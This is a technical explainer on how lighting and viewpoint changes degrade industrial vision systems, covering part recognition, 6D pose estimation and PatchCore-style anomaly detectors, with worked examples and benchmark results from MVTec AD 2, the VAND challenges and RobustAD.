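The hooks were small, black and simply shaped, and were usually photographed on a black surface. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network may have responded to the darkness of the whole image instead of the hook's shape. If so, a dimmer lamp could make other parts look more like the dark ones. This effect is plausible but not established, because their experiment did not vary the lamp separately.

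ConvNeXt also had trouble with one gear, which it recognised in 55.9% of photographs and otherwise tended to label as another gear or as half of a coupling. The researchers estimate that these parts share about half of their appearance. ConvNeXt could still tell some similar parts apart. When trained only on three related fork-shaped parts, it identified them correctly in 93.5% of photographs.

The networks did much worse at checking assembled parts. One task was to tell whether a wheel was facing forwards or backwards and whether it had a screw, which gives four categories. Most networks classified about half or fewer of the 128 photographs correctly. A network that always recognised which way the wheel faced but guessed about the screw would score 50%. ConvNeXt scored 53.1%, mostly because it confused wheels with and without a screw, though it usually got the direction right.

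The other task concerned a rubber sealing ring, or O-ring, on a truck component called a power take-off. The ring could be in place, out of position or missing, with 42 photographs of each condition. ConvNeXt labelled 95.2% of the correct assemblies as correct, but recognised only 21.4% of the displaced rings and 2.4% of the missing ones, or 10 of the 84 faulty assemblies. It labelled most of the other faulty assemblies as correct, and these would be escapes in an inspection station.

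The screw and the ring are small compared with the parts that carry them. Adding a screw to a wheel may change only a few hundred pixels in the image, while a change in viewpoint or light alters nearly all of them. The many irrelevant pixels can outweigh the few relevant ones in the sum that determines the margin, unless training has made the network almost insensitive to the rest of the wheel. Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the larger object's features may dominate what the network learns.

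### Parts that fit several poses

A robot that picks up a part and a program that compares the part with a CAD model both need the part's position and orientation as well as its identity. Engineers call the position and orientation together a 6D pose, because they consist of three coordinates and three angles.

Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Co-Evaluation of Cameras, HDR, and Algorithms for Industrial-Grade 6DoF Pose Estimation*, set out how precise the pose has to be in a factory. The researchers work for Intrinsic, a robotics software company. They measure the error as the maximum vertex distance:

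MVD = maxᵢ ‖P(vᵢ) − T(vᵢ)‖

Here vᵢ is a corner point of the CAD model, P(vᵢ) is where the estimated pose places that point, and T(vᵢ) is where it really is. The MVD is the largest of these position errors, because a peg will not go into its hole if any part of it is too far out. The target is an MVD below 3 mm for 99% of the parts, with the camera 1.5 to 2 metres away. A rotation error of 1.7 degrees is enough to move a point 100 mm from the centre of a part by about 3 mm. Most earlier benchmarks placed the camera at half that distance or less and accepted an average error of 10% of the object's diameter, which could be between 5 and 45 mm.

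The Industrial Plenoptic Dataset (IPD) contains 20 industrial parts in 2,300 arrangements, photographed by 13 cameras. Each arrangement was captured with four exposures and under three lighting conditions. The lighting ranges from 100 lux, roughly the level in a dim corridor, to 100,000 lux, roughly that of direct sunlight, which is too wide a range for any single exposure to cover.

Kalra and colleagues checked the pose estimates by fixing the parts to a robot arm and moving them by known amounts, with an accuracy of up to 0.1 mm. If the estimates are correct, they should change by the same amounts. This method avoids hand-marked poses, which can be wrong by several millimetres.

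Symmetry makes some poses impossible to determine from the image. A plain hexagonal nut looks identical after every turn of 60 degrees, so six orientations fit the same photograph. This is harmless if any of the six will do, but it can lead a network to learn the wrong angle. Suppose a part looks the same at 0 and 180 degrees, each label occurs in half of the training images, and training minimises the squared error in the angle. The prediction with the lowest average error is then 90 degrees, which is wrong for every image. Designers can avoid this by treating equivalent orientations as equal when they calculate the error.

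Near-symmetry is more dangerous, because the feature that distinguishes one view from another matters but may be hard to see. A bracket might look the same both ways round except for one hole. If glare or the edge of a bin hides that hole, the image fits both orientations. If the same hole distinguishes a left-hand bracket from a right-hand one, the image also fits both parts. A small change in the glare can then change the network's answer, even though the bracket's visible shape hardly changes.

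Small tilts are hard to estimate for flat parts. A washer's image narrows into an ellipse as the washer tilts, but very slowly at first. A washer 200 pixels wide still measures 199.2 pixels across its short axis at a tilt of 5 degrees. If blur makes that axis appear one pixel shorter, the estimated tilt rises to 7.7 degrees. The ellipse is also nearly the same whether the washer tilts towards the camera or away from it. *Object Perception Pipeline for Industrial Disassembly*, a paper about taking apart car components, warns that full 6D estimation may give ambiguous or unstable results for flat and symmetric parts.

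Many industrial parts combine these difficulties. *IndustryShapes* (2026), a dataset of five assembly components and tools, includes parts with reflective surfaces, symmetries and no surface texture. Texture gives a network fixed points to recognise on an object. On a smooth metal part, the most prominent marks are often reflections, which move when the lamp or camera moves.

### What larger general-purpose models change

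Alcorn, Madan and their colleagues tested networks that were small by current standards and trained on comparatively few images. A much larger and more varied training set might include enough views and lighting conditions for a model to avoid the mistakes those networks made.

Research findings up to 2023 differed for viewpoint and image quality. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, review a comparison of 52 networks with human observers on 17 sets of altered images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy on average, and two exceeded it. None came close on images that had lost their fine detail through filtering that resembles blur. This matters for inspection because parts can be out of focus.

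The review still found a gap between networks and people when the viewpoint changed. In one experiment it describes, eight networks were correct on roughly 70% to 80% of standard photographs. On difficult views that the experimenters had searched for, most networks scored below 20% and none reached 50%. People could easily recognise the objects in the example views. These were again worst cases, so the results do not show how much a random change of angle would reduce accuracy.

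Madan and colleagues also applied their search to CLIP, a larger model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. They used a program to generate slightly different views of ordinary photographs, and CLIP mislabelled some of them. They give examples but no error rate, and they caution that the generated views may lie outside the range of the training images. These results do not cover the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026, so they do not show whether greater scale has since reduced sensitivity to viewpoint.

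More recent tests have measured general-purpose vision models on industrial parts. The main public competition for pose estimation is the BOP Challenge. Its 2024 round used the BOP-Classic and BOP-H3 collections, according to *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025). A separate collection, BOP-Industrial, includes the IPD parts, XYZ-IBD (15 metal parts piled in bins) and ITODD (28 industrial parts).

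Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BioDet*, used these three sets to test systems that had not been trained on the parts. The systems first render each part's CAD model from many angles to produce templates. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose model that outlines objects, then divides the photograph into candidate regions. DINOv2, another general-purpose model, converts each region and each template into a list of numbers, and the system gives the region the identity of the template it matches best. The comparison also covers finer detail within the region and whether its shape is geometrically consistent with the template.

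Changes in light and surface can cause errors in several of these steps. Low contrast may hide the edge between two parts, so SAM outlines them as one object. A strong reflection may cause SAM to split one part into two regions, or to outline the reflection as a separate object. The templates are rendered, so their highlights do not match those in the photograph. Many industrial cameras also record in greyscale, while SAM and DINOv2 were trained mainly on colour photographs.

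Hu and colleagues report average precision, the measure of missed and false detections that Aghaei and colleagues used for defects. They average it over ten levels of strictness, which require from 50% to 95% overlap between the detected and true outlines. An existing system, SAM-6D, scored 30.0% on IPD, 25.7% on XYZ-IBD, and 39.4% on ITODD, which has good lighting and no background clutter. The datasets differ in parts and cameras, so the higher score on ITODD does not isolate the effect of lighting. But even in good light, large pretrained models were far from reliable at finding and naming parts they had not been trained on.

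The researchers then tried two ways of preparing the images for SAM. In one, they brightened dark photographs. In the other, they used a third general-purpose model to find the tray or bin of parts and cut away everything around it. The table shows the results on IPD with a faster version of SAM.

| Preparation of the IPD images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 28.6% |
| Brightening only | 28.8% |
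| Background removal only | 40.9% |
| Both | 42.2% |

Brightening alone made almost no difference, but dim light may still have caused errors. The program brightened only images whose average pixel value was below 50, and brightening cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. The system made many of its mistakes by matching pieces of the background to parts, and removing the background prevented them.

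On XYZ-IBD, the two steps together raised the score by only 2.9 percentage points. The parts in this dataset lie in piles, so a shiny part is probably most easily confused with the other shiny parts around it. Removing the background cannot separate these parts from each other.

Identification errors also led to errors in the estimated poses. When Hu and colleagues passed the improved detections to the same pose estimator, using the full version of SAM, the average recall of poses rose from 40.9% to 61.9% on IPD, but only from 55.0% to 56.2% on XYZ-IBD. They also observed that the pose was often reliable when the part was correctly identified but its outline was rough. When the identity is wrong, the estimator fits the CAD model of one part to the image of another, so no position or angle can be correct.

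## Why does a harmless change look like a defect to an anomaly detector?

An anomaly detector learns only from good parts, so when a new lamp or camera angle makes the image of a good part unfamiliar, the detector typically gives it a high anomaly score. An identification network makes a different error, confusing one part it has learned with another.

Factories accept this weakness because they can rarely collect better training data. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) calls this the cold-start problem. Listing in advance every way a part could go wrong is costly and complicated. *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Schönfeld, Meert and Blockeel, 2025) describes a typical training set as a few hundred good images and notes that possible defects are often too varied for one dataset to cover. A scratch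 can run in any direction across any part of a casting, and a tool that works today may wear out next month and cause a new fault.

### How a feature-memory detector scores a part

Roth and colleagues introduced PatchCore, a detector that keeps a memory of what small areas of good parts look like. It works as follows:

1. It shrinks the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through a network already trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The network's middle layers supply a patch feature, a list of numbers describing one small area, for each of 784 positions in a 28-by-28 grid. PatchCore averages each feature with its neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to small shifts.
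2. It stores the patch features of all the good training images in a memory bank. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), 200 to 300 images produce some 200,000 features.
3. It thins the bank to save time. It repeatedly picks the feature farthest from all those picked so far, until it has the number it needs. Anomalib's *PatchCore*, the documentation of an open-source version, gives a default of 10%.
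4. For each patch of a new part, it finds the nearest stored feature and measures the distance to it.
5. It takes the largest of the 784 distances as the score of the whole image.
6. The station rejects the part if the score exceeds the threshold.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to one formula:

S = maxₚ minₘ ‖zₚ − m‖

Here zₚ is the feature of patch p in the new image, and m runs over the stored features. The double bars denote straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Roth and colleagues also raise the score when the nearest stored feature is itself unusual among good parts.

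The network in step 1 never trains on the factory's images. Roth and colleagues use its middle layers because the last layers lose fine detail about position and are biased towards classifying everyday photographs. But nothing in this procedure teaches the network to tell a harmless highlight on steel from a scratch.

PatchCore performs very well when conditions stay constant. On MVTec AD, a public dataset of 15 kinds of object and texture, it misclassified 42 of 1,725 test images, although Roth and colleagues used the correct answers for those images to choose the threshold. It also matched the best earlier results with a fifth of the usual training images. A factory could photograph that many parts in one afternoon, but the memory bank would then contain only features from images taken in that afternoon's lighting.

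A small sideways shift of the part affects PatchCore relatively little, because PatchCore compares each patch with stored patches from anywhere in the image. An older method, SPADE, compares each patch only with stored patches from the same position. When Schönfeld and colleagues ran both with the same feature network on MVTec AD, SPADE had an image AUROC of 86.5% and PatchCore 96.8%. Their own method, which searches a small window around the original position, reached 98.2%.

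Rotation is harder to handle than a shift in position because a rotated edge produces a different feature, and searching other positions does not find the original one. VisA, another public dataset, contains two sets of macaroni images. PatchCore's AUROC was 94.6% on the first set but 80.8% on the second, where the pieces are not aligned. The two sets may differ in other ways, so rotation may not account for the whole gap.

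### One distance, several possible causes

Suppose a patch feature had two numbers, and the nearest stored feature to a patch of bare metal is (3, 7). A scratch changes the patch's feature to (6, 7), while glare on an undamaged part changes it to (3, 10). Both are 3 away from the stored feature, so both get a score of 3. The two changes are in different directions, but the score measures only distance. The image's score is the largest patch score, so one patch of glare is enough to reject the part.

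If the training images had included this glare, the memory bank would contain (3, 10). The glare would then score 0, and the scratch would still score 3. An anomaly detector can therefore tolerate a harmless change that it has stored, as long as the change does not resemble a defect.

On real surfaces, a harmless change can look like a defect. In *Sequential PatchCore* (2025), a study of surface inspection, the detector confused water stains with dents. Adding simulated stains to the synthetic data greatly reduced the share of stains it flagged, but the remaining false positives still lowered precision significantly.

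A good part can also get a high anomaly score without any change in lighting if the memory bank holds too few examples of its normal appearance. The thinning step tends to keep features that are far apart, which can leave few stored examples of a common texture. To reduce the resulting false alarms, Sui and colleagues changed this step in their battery-electrode detector to account for how densely normal features cluster.

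A map of the high-scoring patches may not reveal the cause either. Deng checked whether the patches that produced each alarm overlapped the defect that people had marked. For one detector and one type of image, 97.1% of the alarms did. Deng then compared the same maps with defect marks from other images. Of all the defective images, 68.7% had an alarm that overlapped the correct mark, and on average 68.0% had one that overlapped a mark from a different image. The overlap was therefore almost no evidence that the detector had responded to the particular defect.

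This does not prove that something else caused the alarms, because if defects tend to occur in the same place, even a detector that finds them correctly will overlap the marks from other images. The test did separate the two cases on magnetic tiles, where one detector overlapped the correct mark in 26.0% of defective images and a mark from another image in only 5.8%.

### What happens when the scores rise

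In this invented example, the scores of good parts follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Defective parts average 16 with the same spread. A threshold of 13.3 is 1.65 standard deviations above the mean of the good parts, so the station rejects 5% of them. It misses about 9% of the defective ones.

A change in lighting then adds 3 points to the score of every good part. The threshold is now 0.15 standard deviations above the mean score of good parts, so the station rejects 44% of them. An engineer can bring that rate back to 5% by raising the threshold to 16.3. The number of defective parts that pass will depend on how the new light changed their scores.

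| Invented case | Mean score, good parts | Mean score, defective parts | Threshold | Good parts rejected | Defective parts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original light | 10 | 16 | 13.3 | 5% | 9% |
| New light raises good scores only | 13 | 16 | 13.3 | 44% | 9% |
| Same light, threshold raised | 13 | 16 | 16.3 | 5% | 56% |
| New light raises all scores, threshold raised | 13 | 19 | 16.3 | 5% | 9% |

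If all scores rise by 3, raising the threshold solves the problem completely. If only the good parts' scores rise, the same adjustment makes the reject rate look normal while more than half the defective parts pass.

The formula gives two reasons to expect the scores of defective parts to rise less than those of good parts. First, the image score depends only on the highest-scoring patch. If the new light affects the bare metal but not the scratch, the highest patch score on a good part may go from 10 to 13, while the defective part's score stays at 16 because the scratch is still its highest-scoring patch.

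The second reason is geometric. Suppose the new light moves every feature at right angles to the line between it and the nearest point in the memory bank. By Pythagoras' theorem, a movement that raises a distance of 10 to 13 has a length of √(13² − 10²), or about 8.3, and it raises a distance of 16 only to √(16² + 8.3²), or about 18. With the threshold at 16.3 and the same spread, the station would miss about 19% of the defective parts. Misses can also exceed the 56% in the table if the light hides the defect, for example by saturating both the scratch and its surroundings.

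AUROC helps distinguish these cases because it does not change when every score rises equally. In the example, it is 98.3% in the original light but drops to 85.6% if only the good parts' scores rise. If AUROC falls a lot, therefore, no new threshold can restore both old error rates.

In *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used software to alter the test images of MVTec AD. PatchCore's AUROC fell from 98.8% to 91.9% when they changed the brightness and to 60.9% when they changed the contrast. They report that anomaly scores rise by different amounts in different image patches, and that the contrast test was hard partly because defects became hard to see. They used the strongest of five severity levels, so a typical lamp change may reduce AUROC less.

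### Removing the shift without removing the defect

*ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) tested whether the direction of each change, which the distance formula discards, can help separate a shift from a defect. The underlying detector resembles PatchCore but takes its features from DINOv2, the general-purpose model also used in the part-matching systems. It divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers.

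For each patch i, the program subtracts the nearest stored feature mᵢ from the patch's feature zᵢ. The result is a residual, rᵢ = zᵢ − mᵢ, whose length is the ordinary patch score. The program stacks the 256 residuals into a table R and splits it approximately into two parts:

R ≈ L + S

In L, the residuals of many patches are combinations of a few shared directions. In S, only some patches have nonzero values. The initial idea was that noise or a new lamp would push many patches in similar directions and end up mostly in L, while a scratch would affect few patches and remain in S. The filtered score leaves out L and averages the five largest patch lengths in S.

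In one test, Muhamath set the threshold so that 5% of clean images of good bottles exceeded it, then added random noise to the pixels. The unfiltered detector rejected every good bottle, while the filtered one rejected 5%. A fixed threshold can therefore fail completely, but this test used noise, not a change in lighting. Muhamath had also used the bottle images to choose the filter's settings, so the test was likely to favour the filter.

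Raising the threshold would not have fixed the unfiltered detector, because noise made good and defective bottles harder to tell apart. When both had noise, the detector's AUROC fell from 100% on clean images to 72.6%, while the filtered detector reached 92.0%. Noise had much less effect on four other products, where the same level reduced the unfiltered detector's mean AUROC only from 98.9% to 98.8%.

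Muhamath then applied the filter, with the same settings, to AeBAD-S, a set of aero-engine blade photographs in which the lighting and viewpoint differ between training and testing. The table shows the image AUROC with and without the filter for each of the dataset's four defect types, and for the four other products without noise.

| Test images | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| AeBAD-S, all defects | 67.8% | 72.9% |
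| AeBAD-S, ablation | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| AeBAD-S, fracture | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| AeBAD-S, groove | 63.3% | 73.8% |
| AeBAD-S, breakdown | 88.9% | 78.0% |
| Four MVTec AD products, no shift | 98.9% | 91.3% |

The filter improved results where the unfiltered detector was close to chance and worsened them where the detector already worked well. Across all the blades, the gain was 5.1 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 8.1), so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which test images the dataset contained.

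The losses occurred because defects share structure with the shift. Muhamath counted how many independent directions it took to account for 90% of the residuals' energy, the sum of their squared values. The average was about 68 for clean, good bottles, 48 for noisy good ones and 43 for defective ones. The defects were therefore at least as concentrated in a few directions as the noise, so a filter that removes shared directions also removes part of the defect. The number of patches affected doesn't reliably distinguish defects from noise either. A large defect can cover many patches, while glare from a small lamp may cover only a few, so the filter could keep the glare and discard the defect.

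Adding some of L back into the score as a compromise, with a weight of one quarter against three quarters for S, gave an AUROC of 70.8% on the blades and 97.4% on the four clean products. The paper is a single-author preprint that tested one feature network, and it is unknown whether the filter would help on other products. Its negative results still support Muhamath's conclusion that such a filter should not be applied by default.

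The same trade-off arises whenever a detector is made more tolerant of a harmless change. In the two-number example, suppose the glare had produced (6, 8) instead of (3, 10). Storing it as normal would stop the false reject, but it would also lower the score of the scratch at (6, 7) from 3 to 1. Searching the whole image for a match makes a detector more tolerant of movement, but a misplaced feature may then match a normal patch from elsewhere on the part. Straightening each image before inspection can erase a defect if the defect is a crooked component.

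*SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates a detector with up to eight good images from the new conditions, and it describes why correcting the features themselves is difficult. Subtracting one fixed offset cannot correct a disturbance that varies between images, but a more flexible correction may also remove the differences that identify defects.

### Other kinds of detector

A reconstruction-based detector uses a network trained to redraw images of good parts, then scores the difference between each new image and its redrawn version. If the training images didn't include a certain reflection, the network may redraw the surface without it, and the difference causes a false reject. But as Han and colleagues point out, a network that can redraw almost anything can also reproduce the defect, which leaves little difference to score.

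Liao and colleagues also tested ViTAD, a reconstruction-based detector. Under the altered brightness, its AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 98.3% to 65.7%, a much larger drop than PatchCore's. PatchCore's greater robustness did not carry over to Real-IAD, a more difficult set of 30 industrial objects, where ViTAD fell from 82.7% to 60.9% and PatchCore from 90.4% to 62.6%.

A detector may also still rank parts fairly well while marking the wrong areas. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) examined a reconstruction-based model under the real lighting changes in MVTec AD 2. The model rebuilds images from a few prototypes of normal appearance. In one changed lighting condition, the version with six prototypes lost 1.7 percentage points of image AUROC, which measures ranking, but 9.3 points of AU-PRO₀.₀₅, which measures how well the model marks defects. The version with one prototype lost 5.1 and 4.3 points.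 These figures come from a single training run and only 4 to 12 good images per product in each condition, so the exact differences are uncertain.

A supervised defect classifier learns boundaries between good parts and named faults, rather than measuring an image's distance from stored examples of normal parts. A change in light can move an image across a boundary in either direction. The classifier may label a dimmed scratch as good, causing an escape, or label glare as a scratch, causing a false reject.

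With enough labelled examples, a classifier can learn that glare is harmless and a scratch of similar brightness is not. It cannot learn this from images of good parts alone. But the classifier may label a part with an unforeseen fault as "good". An anomaly detector can still reject such a part if the fault makes at least one image patch different enough from everything in its memory.

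## How much accuracy do defect detectors lose when light or viewpoint changes?

Measured losses range from no drop in accuracy to a complete loss of the ability to tell good parts from defective ones. The loss depends on the product, the change, the detector and how researchers make the comparison. In a matched comparison, researchers photograph the same products in regular and altered conditions and score one detector on both sets of images. In a cross-dataset comparison, they compare a detector's score on a new, varied dataset with its score on an older, uniform one. The difference between those two scores reflects harder products and smaller defects as well as the changed conditions.

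Comparing a detector's scores on different datasets can overstate how much accuracy it loses when lighting changes. *Reproducing INP-Former* reports that the reconstruction-based detector INP-Former has an image AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD, which doesn't vary the lighting, and 63.4% on MVTec AD 2, which does. But the same model scores only 68.2% on the MVTec AD 2 images with regular lighting, so about 31 of the 36 percentage points are lost even without a lighting change.

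### Eight products under changing light

MVTec AD 2 can be used for a matched comparison of detector accuracy under different lighting. Heckler-Kram and colleagues built the dataset from more than 8,000 images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. They chose difficult cases, including transparent and overlapping objects and extremely small defects, and every method they tested averaged below 60% AU-PRO.

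The training images show good products in regular light. One hidden test set uses the same light. According to MVTec, the software company that publishes the dataset, a second hidden set shows the same scenes under lighting drawn at random from the four to six conditions recorded for each product. Those conditions include the regular light. If all are equally likely, between a sixth and a quarter of the images in the second set would still have regular light, so the difference in accuracy between the two sets slightly understates the accuracy lost when the lighting really changes.

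In 2025 these two sets served as the test in a public competition, the VAND 3.0 Challenge (VAND stands for Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection). Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, report the scores as F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside a defect, and recall is the share of defect pixels that the detector marks:

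F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector marks 100 pixels, 60 of them correctly, and the defect covers 120 pixels, its precision is 60%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is about 55%. Unlike AUROC and AU-PRO, F1 needs a threshold, so it also falls when new light raises the scores of good surfaces above a threshold chosen for the old light. Because F1 counts pixels rather than parts, a factory cannot work out its false-reject or escape rate from it.

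The table gives the mean F1 over the eight products. The first seven detectors are baselines from the MVTec AD 2 paper, and the next five are the valid entries to the 2025 challenge. The last detector, described in *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026), is an entry to the 2026 round.

| Detector | Group | Regular light | Mixed light | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Baseline | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
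| RD | Baseline | 18.1% | 16.7% | 8% |
| RD++ | Baseline | 19.2% | 16.7% | 13% |
| EfficientAD | Baseline | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| MSFlow | Baseline | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| SimpleNet | Baseline | 17.7% | 8.7% | 51% |
| DSR | Baseline | 10.9% | 9.5% | 13% |
| ISVL | 2025 | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| RoBiS | 2025 | 51.0% | 46.5% | 9% |
| ASEG | 2025 | 50.4% | 44.5% | 12% |
| SuperAD | 2025 | 47.8% | 43.2% | 10% |
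| Filter-Former | 2025 | 44.4% | 39.7% | 11% |
| SuperADD | 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |

MSFlow had the best baseline score in regular light but lost more than half of it in mixed light. PatchCore lost only 8%, but its F1 was just 3.7%, which left little room for a larger drop. Its threshold was probably much of the problem, because PatchCore did far better on AU-PRO₀.₀₅, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On that measure, with images of 512 by 512 pixels, PatchCore fell from 41.9% to 35.8%, a loss of 15%, while EfficientAD fell from 40.0% to 25.3%, a loss of 37%. MSFlow lost 51.1%, according to *SuperAD*. EfficientAD and MSFlow are therefore sensitive to the lighting change on both measures.

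The share of its score that a detector loses is a poor guide to which detector to buy. With images of 256 by 256 pixels, PatchCore lost only 10% of its AU-PRO₀.₀₅, going from 28.8% in regular light to 26.0% in mixed light. With larger images it lost a bigger share, but still scored above 28.8% in mixed light. Every challenge entry also scored higher in mixed light than any baseline did in regular light.

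Most of the 2025 entries built on INP-Former, using larger images and altering training images to imitate other lighting. According to the challenge report by Heckler-Kram and colleagues, no entrants reported running time or memory use, so some entries may be too slow for a production line. Some entries used a different type of model for each product. The 2026 rules required one design and one set of settings for all eight products, and the VAND 4.0 workshop offered a separate prize for the best trade-off between accuracy and efficiency.

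Roming and colleagues' detector met the new rule and still scored higher than the 2025 winner in both kinds of light, although it lost a slightly larger share of its score when the light changed. The scores come from MVTec's official server, but Roming and colleagues made the comparison with earlier entries themselves, and it is not the organisers' 2026 ranking. For ASEG, the comparison also differs from the organisers' results. The organisers report 50.4% in regular light, but the product scores in the comparison average 47.5%. The lower figure would make ASEG's loss 6% instead of 12%.

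An average over eight products can hide a complete failure on one. SuperADD's F1 fell from 11.6% to 0.4% on cans and from 26.4% to 18.4% on wall plugs. These two products account for almost four-fifths of the drop in its average. None of the other six lost more than 2.4 points, and rice gained half a point. The same two products accounted for 71% of ISVL's drop.

Both products were difficult to begin with. Some cans in the public test set have defects that people can barely see, so a small loss of contrast could hide them. Some of the wall plugs are broken, and SuperADD has trouble detecting missing pieces. The loss also depends on the detector. On fabric, RoBiS fell from 87.5% to 73.4%, while SuperADD started at 88.5% and lost only 2.3 points.

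### Which changes in light matter

The challenge scores combine all the altered lighting conditions. *Reproducing INP-Former* reports results for each condition separately, for versions of the model with one and six prototypes. It uses the public part of MVTec AD 2, which has 15 defective images and 4 to 12 good ones per product in each condition. The same scenes appear under each light, so the comparison is matched.

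The table shows how many percentage points each score changed from its value in regular light. The numbered shifts are other lighting changes, and the same number can refer to different changes for different products.

| Lighting | Image AUROC, one prototype | Image AUROC, six prototypes | AU-PRO₀.₀₅, one prototype | AU-PRO₀.₀₅, six prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
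| Underexposed | −2.6 | −4.0 | −3.1 | −4.7 |
| Shift 1 | −5.1 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Shift 2 (seven products) | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −3.4 |
| Shift 3 (seven products) | −6.7 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

On average, underexposure reduced accuracy more than overexposure, which had little effect. Almost all of the AU-PRO₀.₀₅ lost in dim light came from the two transparent products, vials and fruit jelly. With six prototypes, the vials fell from 66.0% to 46.5% and the jelly from 35.8% to 19.4%, while no other product lost as much as one percentage point. The average therefore overstates the loss for products such as rice and sheet metal and understates it for vials.

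The image AUROC of the six-prototype version fell by only 1.7 points under shift 1 because large changes in opposite directions on different objects mostly cancelled out. On walnuts, the AUROC dropped from 94.7% to 56.7%, close to chance. On cans, sheet metal, vials and wall plugs, it rose by 12 to 17 points.

Many of those rises may be noise. Sheet metal has only four good images in each condition, so each is in a quarter of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC. If one good image scores above all the defective ones, the AUROC drops by 25 points. The walnut result is less likely to be noise. It comes from ten good images, it appears in both versions of the model, and the six-prototype version's AU-PRO₀.₀₅ on walnuts also fell, from 64.0% to 22.3%. Dimming or overexposing the walnuts, by contrast, left their AUROC at 94.7%.

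The measured loss depends on the metric, even when the detector's output stays the same. Under shift 1, the six-prototype version lost 9.3 points of AU-PRO when the calculation allowed false marks on up to 5% of good pixels, but 2.3 points when it allowed up to 30%. A detector that finds the defect only after marking much of the good surface scores higher under the looser limit.

The loss also depends on the model's settings. The model uses six prototypes by default because that number worked well on older datasets. On the hidden test sets of MVTec AD 2, its AU-PRO₀.₀₅ with six prototypes fell 6.1 points between regular and mixed light, from 34.5% to 28.5%. With one prototype, the score was higher in regular light and fell about half as much, dropping 3.2 points from 37.1% to 34.0%.

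All of these figures compare good and defective images within a single lighting condition, so they don't measure the errors that arise when the light varies and the threshold does not. For fruit jelly, for example, the six-prototype version's AUROC averaged 75.3% within the four lighting conditions recorded, but was 61.0% when images from all four were ranked together. The combined ranking also compares good jelly in one light with defective jelly in another, and a change of light can raise the score of a good image above that of a defective one. Over all eight products, the average within conditions was 67.0% and the combined figure was 63.4%. The combined figure better describes a station where the lighting varies during the day while the threshold stays fixed.

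### Aero-engine blades and a robot's camera

Fewer published results isolate the effect of viewpoint. AeBAD-S, the aero-engine blade dataset on which Muhamath tested a filter, includes changes in both lighting and viewpoint. It has 521 good training images and 1,639 test images, of which 490 are good and 1,149 are defective.

The AUROC of Muhamath's unfiltered detector was about 31 percentage points lower on the blades than on unaltered MVTec AD images. Because these are different datasets, some of the gap may come from the blades and their defects. Muhamath divides the blade results by type of defect rather than type of shift, and Baitieva and colleagues average their results over the dataset's three types of drift, so neither separates the effect of viewpoint from that of lighting.

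RAD, a dataset of images taken from a robot's changing viewpoints, is better suited to this. Cao and colleagues list it as having 4,765 images of 13 types of object, taken from 68 viewpoints under one lighting condition. Because the lighting is constant, it cannot explain a difference in a detector's score between two viewpoints. However, a good surface may look unfamiliar to the detector from the new viewpoint, or the defect may be hidden. Cheng and colleagues published a different dataset also called RAD, so a score labelled only "RAD" may refer to either.

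### Light, position and background compared

Amazon's RobustAD reports results for lighting and viewpoint changes separately. In *Robust AD*, Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) photographed three products in their original conditions and then under controlled changes, for a total of 4,370 images. The products are metal parts with dents, chips or pores; piles of packets with too many packets, too few packets or a flipped packet; and circuit boards with scratches, melted solder or missing components.

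To summarise the results, Pemula and colleagues introduce the Average Relative Drop (ARD), which compares performance under the changed conditions with performance under the training conditions. Their published values match the following formula:

ARD = (1/K) Σₖ min(0, Aₖ − A₀)

A₀ is the detector's score in the original conditions, Aₖ is its score under change k, and K is the number of changes. A change that improves the score counts as zero. The values are differences in percentage points, not shares of A₀, despite the word "relative" in the name.

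For example, PatchCore had an AUROC of 87.9% on the metal parts in the original conditions. It did better under three changes and lost 7.04, 13.05 and 4.42 points under the other three. ARD counts gains as zero, so it is the total loss of 24.51 points divided by all six changes, or −4.1. If gains could offset losses, the mean change would be only −2.3. Ignoring gains makes sense for inspection, because better detection in one light doesn't make up for defects missed in another.

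The table shows PatchCore's image AUROC for each change that the dataset includes.

| Condition | Metal parts | Packets | Circuit boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.9% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Different lighting | 96.6% | 95.9% | 73.9% |
| Automatic white balance | – | – | 81.6% |
| Shadows | – | 84.3% | 46.7% |
| Position | 89.5% | 61.7% (with rotation) | 67.2% |
| Rotation | 88.3% | 61.7% (with position) | 68.5% |
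| Scale | 80.9% | 75.3% | – |
| Background | 74.9% and 83.5% | 51.2% | – |
| ARD | −4.1 | −26.3 | −28.7 |

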